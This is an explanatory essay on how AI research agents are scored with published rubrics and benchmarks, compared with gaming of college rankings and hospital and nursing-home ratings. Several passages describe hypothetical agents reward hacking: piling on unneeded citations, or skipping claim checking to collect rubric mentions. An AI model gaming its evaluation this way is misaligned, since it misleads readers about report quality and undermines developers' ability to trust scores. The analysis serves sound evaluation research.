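# What happens when research agents are optimized against published quality rubrics

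## Research agents, quality rubrics and institutional rankings

A research agent is an AI product that takes a question, searches for sources over many steps and writes a report with citations. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one, usually under the name "deep research". These reports have no answer key, so developers and evaluators score them with a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a good report on the question should meet. Some of the best-known rubrics are public, and developers also train agents against similar ones. Universities and hospitals have faced published scoring formulas for decades, and researchers have documented how they responded. How much those findings apply to research agents depends partly on how closely the formulas resemble the rubrics.

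### From question to report

A research agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a search query, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again until it has enough to write a report. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) reports that one attempt often takes hundreds of searches. Some agents work in one long session, while Meituan's agent uses separate sessions to plan, to research each section and to edit the combined draft (*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2026). The finished reports are long and contain many references. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked citations against the cited pages and found that Google's Gemini agent averaged 111 supported citations per report.

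Some research questions have a single answer. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which material has a certain band gap and dislocation density. The answer is gallium nitride, which a few lines of code could check. One of the paper's own tasks instead asks whether social media has done society more good or harm overall. Two excellent reports could pick different areas of life, rely on different studies and reach opposite verdicts. A single report could also be partly right and partly wrong, and the web pages it draws on may change next month.

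Checking citations catches only some false claims. A judge can open each cited page and see whether it supports the sentence, but Li, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *DeepResearch Bench II* that false information passes this check if it faithfully cites an unreliable page. Asking a model to give a whole report a single mark also works poorly. When Du and colleagues tried scoring reports one at a time in preliminary experiments, the models tended to give high marks to everything. Breaking the judgment into criteria at least lets readers see where the marks came from.

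### How a rubric becomes a number

A judge, usually another language model, reads the report and decides for each criterion whether the report meets it. The scoring program then multiplies each verdict by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. In the version Sharma and colleagues use, the total is divided by the largest number of points a report could earn:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

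Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it does not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a report meets it by committing the fault.

In a made-up example, a user asks for advice on replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump. The rubric gives +5 for comparing running costs, +3 for naming a subsidy the user could claim, +2 for presenting the comparison in a table and −4 for quoting performance figures without a source. A report that compares the costs in a table but names no subsidy and quotes unsourced figures earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of a possible 10, for a score of 0.3.

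The first three items are presence criteria, which reward a report for containing something, and the fourth is an absence criterion, which rewards it for avoiding a fault. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so a blank page scores 0 and a report that contains everything and avoids the fault scores 1. Our imaginary author could raise the score to 0.7 by deleting the unsourced figures, or to 0.6 by leaving them in and adding a sentence about a subsidy. A report with the fault and none of the rewarded content would score −0.4. The software that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe in *Autorubric* raises negative scores to zero. For a rubric made up entirely of penalties, it subtracts the penalties from 1.

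Allowing partial credit can change a report's score considerably. The conference version, *ResearchRubrics* (2026), gives the example of a report on social media that meets a +5 criterion, misses a +3 criterion and partly commits a −4 fault by making blanket claims about mental health without citations. With half marks, the fault deducts 2 points and the total is 3. With only yes or no allowed, "partly" becomes "no", so nothing is deducted and the total is 5. Divided by the eight available points, these totals give scores of 0.375 and 0.625.

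Judge models also agree with humans much less when partial credit is allowed. Sharma and colleagues compared three judge models with nine human annotators using macro F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and weights each possible verdict equally. Agreement was about 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts, but fell to 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly met" was also an option.

### Three public benchmarks

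Developers of research agents commonly report results on three benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Two come largely from the same group, at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone. The third comes mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models.

| | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
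|---|---|---|---|
| First released as a paper | June 2025 | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Tasks | 100 | 132 | 101 |
| Criteria | up to about 25 per task | 9,430 (about 71 per task) | 2,593 (about 26 per task) |
| Author of the criteria | the judge model | a model, working from expert articles; people then revised them | people |
| Score | relative to a reference report | share of criteria passed | weighted points over maximum points |

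People with doctorates or more than five years' experience in a field proposed the tasks for DeepResearch Bench, half of them in Chinese and half in English. The mix of topics follows that of 44,019 real questions filtered from chatbot logs. But the judge model writes the criteria. For each task, it divides the marks among comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability several times and averages the results. It then writes weighted criteria under each heading.

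The judge marks two reports side by side: the one under test (the target) and a reference report that Google's Gemini agent produced in April 2025. The final score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{target}}{\text{target} + \text{reference}}$$

so 50 means parity with the reference. In the first round of tests the Gemini agent itself scored 48.88, about where one would expect the author of the reference reports to land.

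Under this formula, a score of 55 means that the judge gave the report about 22% more marks than the reference, not that the report met 55% of some standard. The formula also compresses high scores. If the judge marks out of ten and gives the reference an 8, a perfect report scores 100 × 10/18, or about 55.6. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences rather than absolute values. In September 2026 the four products that Meituan compared all scored between 50.2 and 55.3, but these scores are not on the same scale as those from 2025 because the judge was newer.

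According to its project page, *DeepResearch Bench* switched its judge to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May 2026, after a trial on 200 reports that human experts had already marked. The switch was needed because Google was about to retire the old judge. Given two reports, GPT-5.5 preferred the same one as the experts 73% of the time. The project puts agreement among the human annotators at about 69%, so the experts often disagreed with each other too. A separate procedure tests whether cited pages support the claims attached to them, but its results do not count toward the quality score.

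Li and colleagues built DeepResearch Bench II partly to address weaknesses they saw in the first version. They had a model turn each of 132 openly licensed expert articles into a task with criteria, then checked each article against its own criteria. If an article met fewer than 90% of its criteria for either information or analysis, the model had to start again. Human annotators revised what passed this check, and specialists spent more than 400 hours on a final review, an average of roughly two and a half minutes per criterion.

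The criteria contain the expected answer. Li and colleagues contrast checking whether a report gave reasons for the loss of labour in small cities with checking whether it named a mismatch in the structure of jobs. A judge that knows nothing about the subject can make the second check, and a fluent but wrong answer fails it. In the first results, OpenAI's agent led with 45.4% overall, scoring 40% on recalling information, 50% on analysis and 89% on presentation. The overall score is far below the presentation score because every criterion counts equally and few concern presentation.

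Since the source articles are on the open web, an agent could find one and copy from it. The evaluation code therefore blocks certain sources, and according to the *DeepResearch Bench II* project page, a criterion scores −1 if the report satisfies it by relying on a blocked source.

ResearchRubrics is the most labour-intensive of the three. Its 101 tasks and their criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about an hour per criterion if all of that time is counted toward the criteria. One person drafted each task and its rubric, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning that they had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were skilled at designing tasks. They knew the areas they worked on but were not specialists in each question. Criteria are weighted from −5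 to +5, and those weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory. In the first tests, with half marks allowed, Gemini's agent earned 67.7% of the available points and OpenAI's earned 66.4%.

All three projects publish nearly everything, including their tasks, criteria and scoring code, and DeepResearch Bench also publishes its reference reports. A developer can therefore score its own agent as often as it likes before anyone else sees a result. To appear on the official public DeepResearch Bench leaderboard, the developer emails the maintainers its finished reports and a temporary key to cover the cost of the judge. The maintainers also ask for a link that lets others reproduce the results, but for a closed product this may be just the product page.

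### What the scores are used for

The most direct use of a rubric is as a training signal. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, is the only feedback in this process, so the model learns whatever raises it.

Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for reports, where no program can check the answer. OpenAI's 2025 system card for Deep Research, as Meituan summarises it, described reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics. Newer work also trains the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared several sources of reward for the same underlying agent, including a general rubric written by people, rubrics written by GPT-5, and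 rubrics from a purpose-built model trained with reinforcement learning. The purpose-built model's rubrics produced the best agent on every dimension of DeepResearch Bench. Because the benchmark's criteria were also written by a model, this result shows that training on one rubric can raise the score on another, but it doesn't show that readers got better reports.

Engineers use rubrics more slowly and by hand. They change a prompt, a search tool or an editing stage, run the agent again and keep the version that scores higher. Separate verdicts on each criterion help because, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, a system can use them to work on the criteria it failed, which a single overall mark would not identify. An engineer sees the score and chooses how to respond, whereas reinforcement learning can fit an agent to a rubric's quirks without anyone at the company noticing them.

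Public comparisons influence a developer through the customers, journalists and investors who look at the leaderboard. This is the use of a benchmark that most resembles a college ranking, but one benchmark can serve several purposes. Meituan tested design choices for its agent on subsets of the same public benchmarks it later used to compare itself with rivals.

Leaderboards also rank agents even when their scores differ only slightly, and the ranks alone don't show whether a difference is statistically significant. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to score three agents on a fourth benchmark, ResearcherBench. Gemini's agent came first with both judges, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant with only one of them.

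### College rankings

The American magazine U.S. News & World Report published its first college ranking in 1983. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the Rankings*, recount that the early editions were fairly simple surveys of reputation, and that in 1988 the magazine began annual rankings that added statistics, many of them submitted by the colleges. Much as in scoring with a rubric, U.S. News puts each indicator on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight, adds the results and sorts the colleges by the total.

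For national universities, the edition of September 2024 used these weights:

| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation and retention, including results for low-income students and results against a predicted rate | 42% |
| Reputation among senior staff at other universities | 20% |
| Faculty pay, student–faculty ratio and share of full-time faculty | 11% |
| Spending per student | 8% |
| Admission test scores | 5% |
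| Graduates' debt | 5% |
| Share of graduates who earn more than people with only a high-school diploma | 5% |
| Research citations | 4% |

Presidents, provosts and admissions deans fill in the reputation survey, so colleges rate their own competitors. Federal data cover debt and earnings, and the publisher Elsevier supplies the citation figures. Colleges report much of the rest themselves, either to U.S. News or to the federal government.

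The data don't determine the weights in a ranking. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder call the weights arbitrary and see no good reason why, for instance, reputation should count twice as much as selectivity. They describe an online tool by the law professor Jeffrey Stake that lets prospective students rank law schools using their own weights. Students can weight factors such as bar pass rates, academic reputation and the presence of a Tibetan restaurant within 600 metres, and different choices put different schools on top.

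A rank also differs from a rubric score because it depends on how others perform. Every research agent could, in principle, pass every criterion of DeepResearch Bench II, but only one law school can be first, and a school drops when another passes it. Espeland and Sauder found that a tenth of a point on one criterion could be enough to change a school's position.

### Hospital report cards

Hospitals treat different patients, which makes their results hard to compare. The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because every research agent is supposed to face the same questions. The best surgeons may well get the sickest patients, so ranking hospitals by raw death rate would penalize those surgeons. The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects a hospital's results for how ill its patients were.

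New York State has published risk-adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery since the early 1990s. Statisticians use records from the whole state to estimate how likely each patient was to die, given age, other illnesses and the condition of the heart. The sum of these probabilities for a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. The hospital's adjusted rate is its actual deaths divided by its expected deaths, multiplied by the statewide death rate.

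Suppose a hospital performs 500 operations and 12 patients die, in a state where the average death rate is 2%. Its raw rate is 2.4%, which is above average. If the model predicted 15 deaths because the patients were so ill, the adjusted rate is 12/15 × 2%, or 1.6%, which is below average. The prediction is based on what hospital staff record about each patient before surgery, and the state audits samples of those records.

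Star ratings combine many such measures into one rating. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, gives most general hospitals one to five stars. Under the method it introduced in 2021, deaths, safety of care, readmissions and patients' experience each count for 22% of the total score, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. If a hospital has too few cases to score in one of these five groups, CMS spreads that group's weight over the others. CMS then uses a clustering procedure to sort hospitals with similar totals into the five star levels, so a hospital's rating depends partly on how other hospitals scored.

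CMS works out deaths and readmissions mainly from Medicare's billing and enrolment records, although hospital staff assign the codes in the billing records. Hospitals report infections themselves through a national surveillance system, and patients answer a standard survey about their stay.

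## How gaming differs from improvement

Gaming means raising a score in ways that don't improve the quality it should track. For example, a college might raise its U.S. News score by helping more students graduate, which is improvement. It might also raise the score by leaving its teaching unchanged and counting its graduates in a more flattering way, which is gaming. Most real cases are less clear.

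### Reactivity

In a 2007 paper on law-school rankings, Espeland and Sauder used the term reactivity for the way people "change their behavior in reaction to being evaluated, observed, or measured". Psychologists treat reactivity as a nuisance, because people who know an experimenter is watching may not behave as usual. But Kaidesoja (2022) points out in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* that policymakers often count on it. For example, publishing hospitals' death rates would achieve little if no hospital acted on them.

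Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind reactivity. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act as if a ranking were true and so make it truer. The presidents and provosts who fill in the U.S. News reputation survey can't know hundreds of rival colleges well. If they rely on last year's ranking, it helps produce this year's. Applicants and donors may follow the ranking too, so a college that starts slightly ahead for no good reason can end up with better students and more money.

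The other mechanism is commensuration, which makes unlike things comparable by putting them on a common scale. A law school that trains lawyers for its own town has a different purpose from one that trains them for Wall Street, but a magazine ranking puts one forty places above the other and makes them competitors. The comparison also leaves out anything the scale omits. Kaidesoja notes that the 2014 U.S. News law-school formula had no indicator for teaching quality or ties to the local community.

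Rubrics also put different kinds of flaws on a single scale. In the heat-pump rubric, for instance, an unsourced performance figure counts as slightly worse than a missing subsidy. A leaderboard ranking can also be self-fulfilling if customers flock to the top agent and their money pays for better search tools.

Neither mechanism requires cheating, and some of the resulting changes are good. Espeland and Sauder treat gaming as one effect of reactivity, alongside changes in how schools spend money and how staff understand their jobs.

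The education researcher Daniel Koretz sorts such responses more finely. His list, quoted in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), gives seven ways teachers prepare pupils for high-stakes tests: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing want the first three, hardly anyone defends cheating, and people disagree about the other three. For example, a teacher might reallocate lessons from an untested topic to a tested one, and whether pupils gain depends on which topic mattered more.

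### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. As quoted by the economists Takeda and Ueda, it says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ...". Goodhart was talking about monetary policy. Central banks had targeted certain measures of money because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, and the relationships then broke down.

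The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces what appears to be Goodhart's recollection of the episode. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could have explained some of the breakdown, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked as targets. Goodhart adds that he intended the "law" as a humorous, throwaway line.

Most people know a different version of Goodhart's law, which Open Risk Manual's *Goodhart’s Law* gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article about audit in British universities. Her version applies far beyond statistical relationships in monetary policy. It also drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it too strong, because some measures remain good measures after they become targets.

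The psychologist Donald Campbell, as quoted by Kaidesoja, claimed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the "more subject" it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the "more apt" it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. A police force under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes could distort the statistic by not recording crimes it had no hope of solving. It could also corrupt the policing itself by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to break-ins they had nothing to do with.

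Reward hacking is a term from reinforcement learning. It describes a system that earns more reward by doing worse at what its designers wanted. Formally, let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the system's behaviour before and after some change, and let $J$ be the average result that each behaviour produces. The change is reward hacking if

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi') > J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

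Gaming is slightly broader, since it includes cases where the score rises and quality stays the same. It also covers people and institutions.

Suppose agents that cite more pages have usually done better research, and a company starts rewarding its agent for the number of pages it cites. The agent learns to put three citations on every sentence. The count is now a poor measure of research quality, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the research may be no worse. If the agent also stops looking for contrary evidence because it is busy collecting extra pages for points it has already established, Campbell's second claim applies as well. The agent's behavior is also reward hacking, assuming the company wanted good research.

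Both laws describe tendencies, but they don't specify how much optimization pressure a measure can withstand or what would make one measure more robust than another. Economic models are more useful for those questions.

### Ten hours of work

Suppose an agent has ten hours to spend on checking a report's claims or adding things the rubric requires it to mention. Suppose also that an hour of checking adds 1 unit of value for the reader and 0.1 to the score, while an hour of adding mentions adds 0.3 units for the reader and 0.9 to the score.

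| Plan | Score | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of checking | 1 | 10 |
| Five hours of each | 5 | 6.5 |
| Ten hours of adding mentions | 9 | 3 |

If the agent spends $c$ hours checking and the rest adding mentions, its score is $9 - 0.8c$ and the reader gets $3 + 0.7c$ units of value. Moving an hour from checking to mentions therefore raises the score by 0.8 and reduces the value to the reader by 0.7. The agent scores highest when it does no checking, which gives the reader 3 units of value out of a possible 10.

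The example involves no fraud. The mentions are real and somewhat useful to the reader, and the rubric gives a little credit for checking. The reader loses out because the score overvalues mentions relative to checking. This is effort shifting, in which work moves from activities that earn little or no credit to activities that earn more.

### Paying for some tasks and not others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the narrow skills tested.

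In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the employer can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured results. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, or if the measurement contains no noise, and the teacher still does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

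Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost to the teacher of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

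Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of effort is worth 10 on basic skills and 12 on higher-order thinking, and that each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on higher-order thinking. The best bonus for basic skills is 10 − (12 × ½) = 4, well below the 10 that the measured work is worth. If each extra unit displaced a full unit, the formula would give a negative bonus, 10 − 12 = −2. If the two tasks helped each other, so that $C_{12}$ was negative, the bonus should be higher than 10.

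Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a builder to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the builder will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can simply ask for some care. Once there is a bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so the builder spends none. Because the model assumes that a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

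That remedy doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because a model that receives the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from the attempts, whereas a builder on a fixed fee still builds. Habits from a model's earlier training, such as checking its sources, may partly parallel the builder's willingness to work, but heavy training on a rubric could wear them away. The basic problem does carry over whenever searches or words are limited, because unscored work then competes with scored work. The evidence from law schools and nursing homes concerns how far institutions shift their effort toward what is scored.

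Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, besides paying a smaller bonus, employers can restrict competing activities or divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. For a research agent, this might mean limiting the length of the report or having a separate agent, with its own reward, check the claims.

### When a score can reward real work

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, unlike in the ten-hour example, an activity can still be worth choosing when a substitute takes less effort, provided the activity improves several measured results at once.

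In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both by studying, raise the test score by cheating, or raise the homework score by copying answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. In four hours, a student can get 8 on both by studying, 6 on both by cheating for two hours and copying for two, or 12 on the test and 0 on the homework by only cheating. With these numbers, studying earns the best grade as long as the test makes up between a third and two-thirds of it. If only the test counts, cheating earns the best grade.

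To replace an hour of studying without losing any points, the student needs two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If the shortcuts added 5 points an hour instead of 3, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and the student could use the other 12 to score still higher. No weighting would then make studying the best choice. In general, if $s_T$ and $s_W$ are the points that an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and $c_T$ and $c_W$ are the points that an hour of the matching shortcut adds, the teacher can get the student to spend all the time studying only if

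$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \ge 1.$$

The general theorem extends this to any number of activities and measured results. If some combination of activities can improve every measured result at least as much as an hour of the desired activity does, but with less than an hour of effort, no scoring rule that rewards better results can get the agent to do any of the desired activity. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the results makes it optimal to spend all the time on the desired activity. The theorem also covers combinations of desired activities. If any rule of this kind works, a weighted sum works too, so in the model a developer gains nothing by replacing a rubric's simple addition with something more elaborate.

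In the ten-hour example, adding mentions for under seven minutes raises the score as much as an hour of checking. Adjusting that score can't help, but the evaluator could add a second score by testing a random sample of the report's claims. Each hour of checking would add 0.9 to the new score, while adding mentions would add nothing, however long it continues. If the two scores count equally, ten hours of checking earn 1 + 9 = 10 points and ten hours of adding mentions earn 9, so the plan with the highest score is now also the best one for the reader.

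The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows every available activity and what each contributes to the scores. Developers of research agents know much less, and training may find a shortcut that nobody listed. A single shortcut can reverse the result if it takes little enough effort. The model also assumes that scores rise smoothly with effort, whereas a rubric criterion often awards its points once, after which further effort adds nothing. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies a setting closer to this, in which agents put in enough effort to be reasonably likely to pass and may not fully know the rule they face.

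### A test for gaming

As a working test, an episode counts as gaming if the score rises while an independent measure of the same quality stays flat or falls. A measure is independent if it doesn't feed into the score or share its weaknesses. A second judge model that rewards the same tricks as the first would not qualify.

Whether a change counts as gaming depends on where the agent started. In the ten-hour example, an agent that switches from five hours of each activity to ten hours of adding mentions is gaming, because its score rises from 5 to 9 while the reader's value falls from 6.5 to 3. An agent that previously did nothing and now spends ten hours adding mentions raises the reader's value from 0 to 3. By this test it has improved, because the test does not measure how far it falls short of the 10 it could have delivered.

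Suppose a college is ranked partly by its share of classes with fewer than 20 students, a measure U.S. News once used. The college has a seminar of 25 students and a lecture of 200. It caps the seminar at 19 and moves the other six students to the lecture. Half of its classes are now small, up from none, but most students are in the larger lecture, so the average student's class grows from 181 to 190. If the measure is meant to reward personal attention, this is gaming. If the college had instead hired someone to teach the six students separately, the average would have fallen slightly, and the cap would have been a small improvement.

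A hospital might start giving a recommended drug on time because a formula scores it on doing so. If the drug works and the patients need it, they benefit whatever the hospital's reasons. Policymakers hope for this kind of reactivity. It would become gaming if staff met the deadline by giving the drug to people before finding out whether they needed it, and those patients did no better.

In the third case, an agent adds correct citations nobody needs, such as four sources for the boiling point of water. Every one would pass a citation check. If quality means how easily readers can verify the claims they rely on, a suitable measure would be how quickly and accurately they do so. The extra citations wouldn't improve that measure, and would lower it if readers had to hunt through them for the important source. By that definition, the agent has gamed the score without writing anything false.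 If quality means only the number of supported citations, the agent has improved, which is a good reason not to define quality that way.

### Where the test gives no verdict

Often no independent measure exists. Research reports have no answer key, and Kaidesoja argues that the problem is deeper for universities, since people disagree about what makes a university good. If a report covers more ground but contains more mistakes, readers may disagree about whether it is better. Evaluators can apply the test to coverage and accuracy separately, but they can't use it to decide how much each should count.

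A measure may also be too noisy to show a real improvement. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a year for a condition that kills 5% of them, and a drug given on time would cut this to 4%. That means eight deaths a year instead of ten, but chance alone typically moves the count by about three. A flat death rate at one hospital would therefore be poor evidence of gaming. Trials of the drug, or results from many hospitals, would be more informative. A real improvement could also be hidden if patients were sicker than before and the death rate wasn't adjusted for risk.

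A higher score can be self-fulfilling when it raises a measure that is supposed to be independent of it. A college that games its way up a ranking may attract stronger applicants, and its graduation rate may then rise without any change in its teaching. The best evidence of better teaching would be how much its students learn compared with similar students elsewhere, but few colleges measure that.

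Real episodes also often mix gaming with improvement. If an agent's score rises by 20 points and readers find its reports slightly better, the episode doesn't count as gaming under the test, even though most of the gain may not reflect better reports. Comparing the sizes of the two changes is then more informative, if both can be put on a common scale.

The test does not depend on intent. A hospital that cares only about its star rating may still save lives, while a dean who believes in small seminars may still leave the average student in a larger class. Motives are also hard to establish from outside, because an institution can nearly always give a respectable reason for a change that raises its score. Training can produce gaming even if the model has no representation of the rubric and nobody at the company wanted the result, so experiments on trained models can show gaming just by comparing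 the reward with a separate measure of quality.

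## Shifting effort toward what is scored

An institution that shifts effort, like the agent with ten hours to spend, does more of what the formula counts and less of something else. Whether this leaves anyone worse off depends on what the institution gave up. That is often hard to find out, because institutions rarely keep figures on work they have stopped doing.

### Scholarships and brochures at law schools

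For their research on the U.S. News law-school ranking, Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than 200 people, including deans, admissions and career staff, professors and prospective students. One dean said that the school now began almost everything it did by asking how it would affect the ranking.

Scores on the LSAT, the standard admission test, made up about an eighth of the formula in those years. U.S. News generally used the class median, which changes with some admissions decisions but not others. In a class of five with scores of 155, 157, 160, 163 and 168, the median is 160. Replacing the student who scored 157 with one who scored 163 raises the median to 163, while replacing that student with one who scored 145 leaves it at 160.

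A scholarship can therefore raise a school's rank if it attracts a high scorer, but not if the same money goes to a poorer student with an ordinary score. Many law schools increased scholarships for high scorers and cut those for poorer students with ordinary scores. Law schools as a group gained little, because the bidding moved high scorers between schools without creating more of them. Students who needed help with tuition bore some of the cost.

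Career office staff told Espeland and Sauder that they now spent much more time finding out whether every graduate had a job, and less time counselling students and contacting employers. Some felt torn over whether to advise a student to wait for a better offer or take the first one, which would count as employment when the statistics were due. Better tracking gives applicants more complete information about a school's graduates, but students are worse off if they take the wrong job to meet a reporting deadline.

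The clearest waste was in advertising. Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures, which they sent only to staff at other law schools, who might fill in the reputation survey. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean threw them straight into the recycling bin. Schools kept sending them because ranks are relative. If every school had stopped, none would have dropped in rank, but a school that stopped alone risked falling.

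Interviews are good evidence of how administrators made these decisions but weaker evidence of how much money or time moved. Staff may blame rankings for cuts that had other causes, and a law school might want high-scoring students even if nobody ranked it. The study makes a strong case that effort shifted, but it didn't measure what students learned, and its evidence of harm comes mostly from the people who made the changes.

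### Northeastern's climb

Northeastern University in Boston rose from 162nd among national universities in the U.S. News rankings in 1996 to 49th in 2013. Max Kutner's 2014 article in *Boston* magazine, *How to Game the College Rankings*, describes how Richard Freeland, who became president in 1996, set out to improve the university's numbers in the ranking formula. His successor, Joseph Aoun, raised the ranking further.

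| What Northeastern did | What it could raise in the formula | Plausible benefit to students |
|---|---|---|
| Built residence halls | Retention and graduation | Substantial, if living on campus helped students stay enrolled |
| Hired more full-time faculty | Faculty measures and class size | Substantial, if the new staff taught undergraduates |
| Capped many classes at 19 | Share of classes with fewer than 20 students | Small, and possibly negative if other classes grew |
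| Adopted the Common Application, a form that many colleges accept | Number of applicants, and so the share rejected | Easier applications, but no better teaching |
| Courted leaders of other universities | Reputation survey | None directly |

Northeastern's residence halls are the strongest example in the ranking's favor. U.S. News gave heavy weight to retention and graduation, and a student who finishes a degree has usually gained something important. Northeastern had long been a commuter university, so housing was a reasonable way to keep students enrolled. If the formula led the university to build the halls sooner, students benefited.

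The cap of 19 students is harder to defend. Like the imaginary college's seminar cap, it helped students only to the extent that the university also opened new sections with new teachers, and readers couldn't tell from the published class-size figure whether it had.

Northeastern's 113-place rise doesn't show how much each change contributed, or how much education improved. A higher rank may have attracted stronger applicants, who then raised the rank further. Northeastern is also famous because it succeeded. Other universities may have studied the formula just as closely without rising much, so its rise is a poor guide to what such a campaign usually achieves.

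### Nursing homes after the five-star ratings

CMS began giving nursing homes one to five stars in December 2008. Each overall rating starts with state health inspections. CMS then adds or removes stars for staffing and for clinical measures such as pressure sores and physical restraints. In the early years, homes supplied the clinical data and reported their own staffing. CMS later switched to payroll records for staffing. CMS grades inspections on a curve within each state, so the share of homes at each inspection rating stays about the same. A general rise in overall ratings therefore has to come mainly from staffing and the clinical measures.

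Ratings rose substantially. *Association Between 5-Star Nursing Home Report Card Ratings and Potentially Preventable Hospitalizations* (Ryskina, Konetzka and Werner, 2018) tested whether fewer patients were hospitalized as a result. It used Medicare hospital claims and nursing homes' clinical assessments from 2007 to 2010 to compare how closely ratings tracked hospitalizations before and after CMS published the star ratings. Hospitalizations among short-term patients, who go to a nursing home to recover after a hospital stay, did not improve to match the ratings, and the link between the two became slightly weaker.

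An invented example shows why a weaker link between stars and hospitalization matters. Suppose ten five-star homes each send 15% of their patients back to hospital, and five three-star homes each send back 21%. If the three-star homes then earn five stars without changing their hospitalization rate, the average for five-star homes rises from 15% to 17%. A family choosing a five-star home now faces a higher average risk than before, even though no home has become worse.

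Besides superficial improvement, another possible explanation for the result, noted by Ryskina and colleagues, is that sicker patients may have started going to better-rated homes once the stars were public, which could have hidden a real improvement. CMS launched the ratings nationwide, so there was no comparable group of unrated American homes. The study also covers only the first two years of the ratings, and its result for short-term patients may not apply to permanent residents.

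Research on permanent nursing home residents suggests how a home could improve on the scored measures without preventing many hospital stays. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* (Fuller, Goldfield and colleagues, 2019) examined potentially preventable hospital admissions and emergency visits among 439,011 residents of 12,883 homes in 2010 and 2011. The main causes included blood infections, pneumonia, confusion and gastroenteritis, none of which the existing quality measures covered. A home could therefore have neglected pneumonia with little direct effect on its clinical score. The study doesn't compare homes before and after the ratings began, so it can't show that the ratings led homes to put less effort into preventing pneumonia.

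Hospitalization is also the wrong test for some of the changes. A resident whose home stops tying her to a chair is better off whether or not she later goes to hospital. The flat hospitalization result therefore doesn't show that homes faked their progress on restraints or pressure sores. It is evidence against the broader assumption, which most families would make, that a home that gains a star has become better overall.

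### When shifted effort is improvement

Supporters of scoring can accept nearly all of this and still defend scoring. Espeland and Sauder report that supporters say rankings give applicants information they couldn't otherwise get, hold schools to account and show them where they need to improve. Supporters can also argue that people chose the scored items because they matter, and that the work institutions dropped may have been less useful than its defenders remember.

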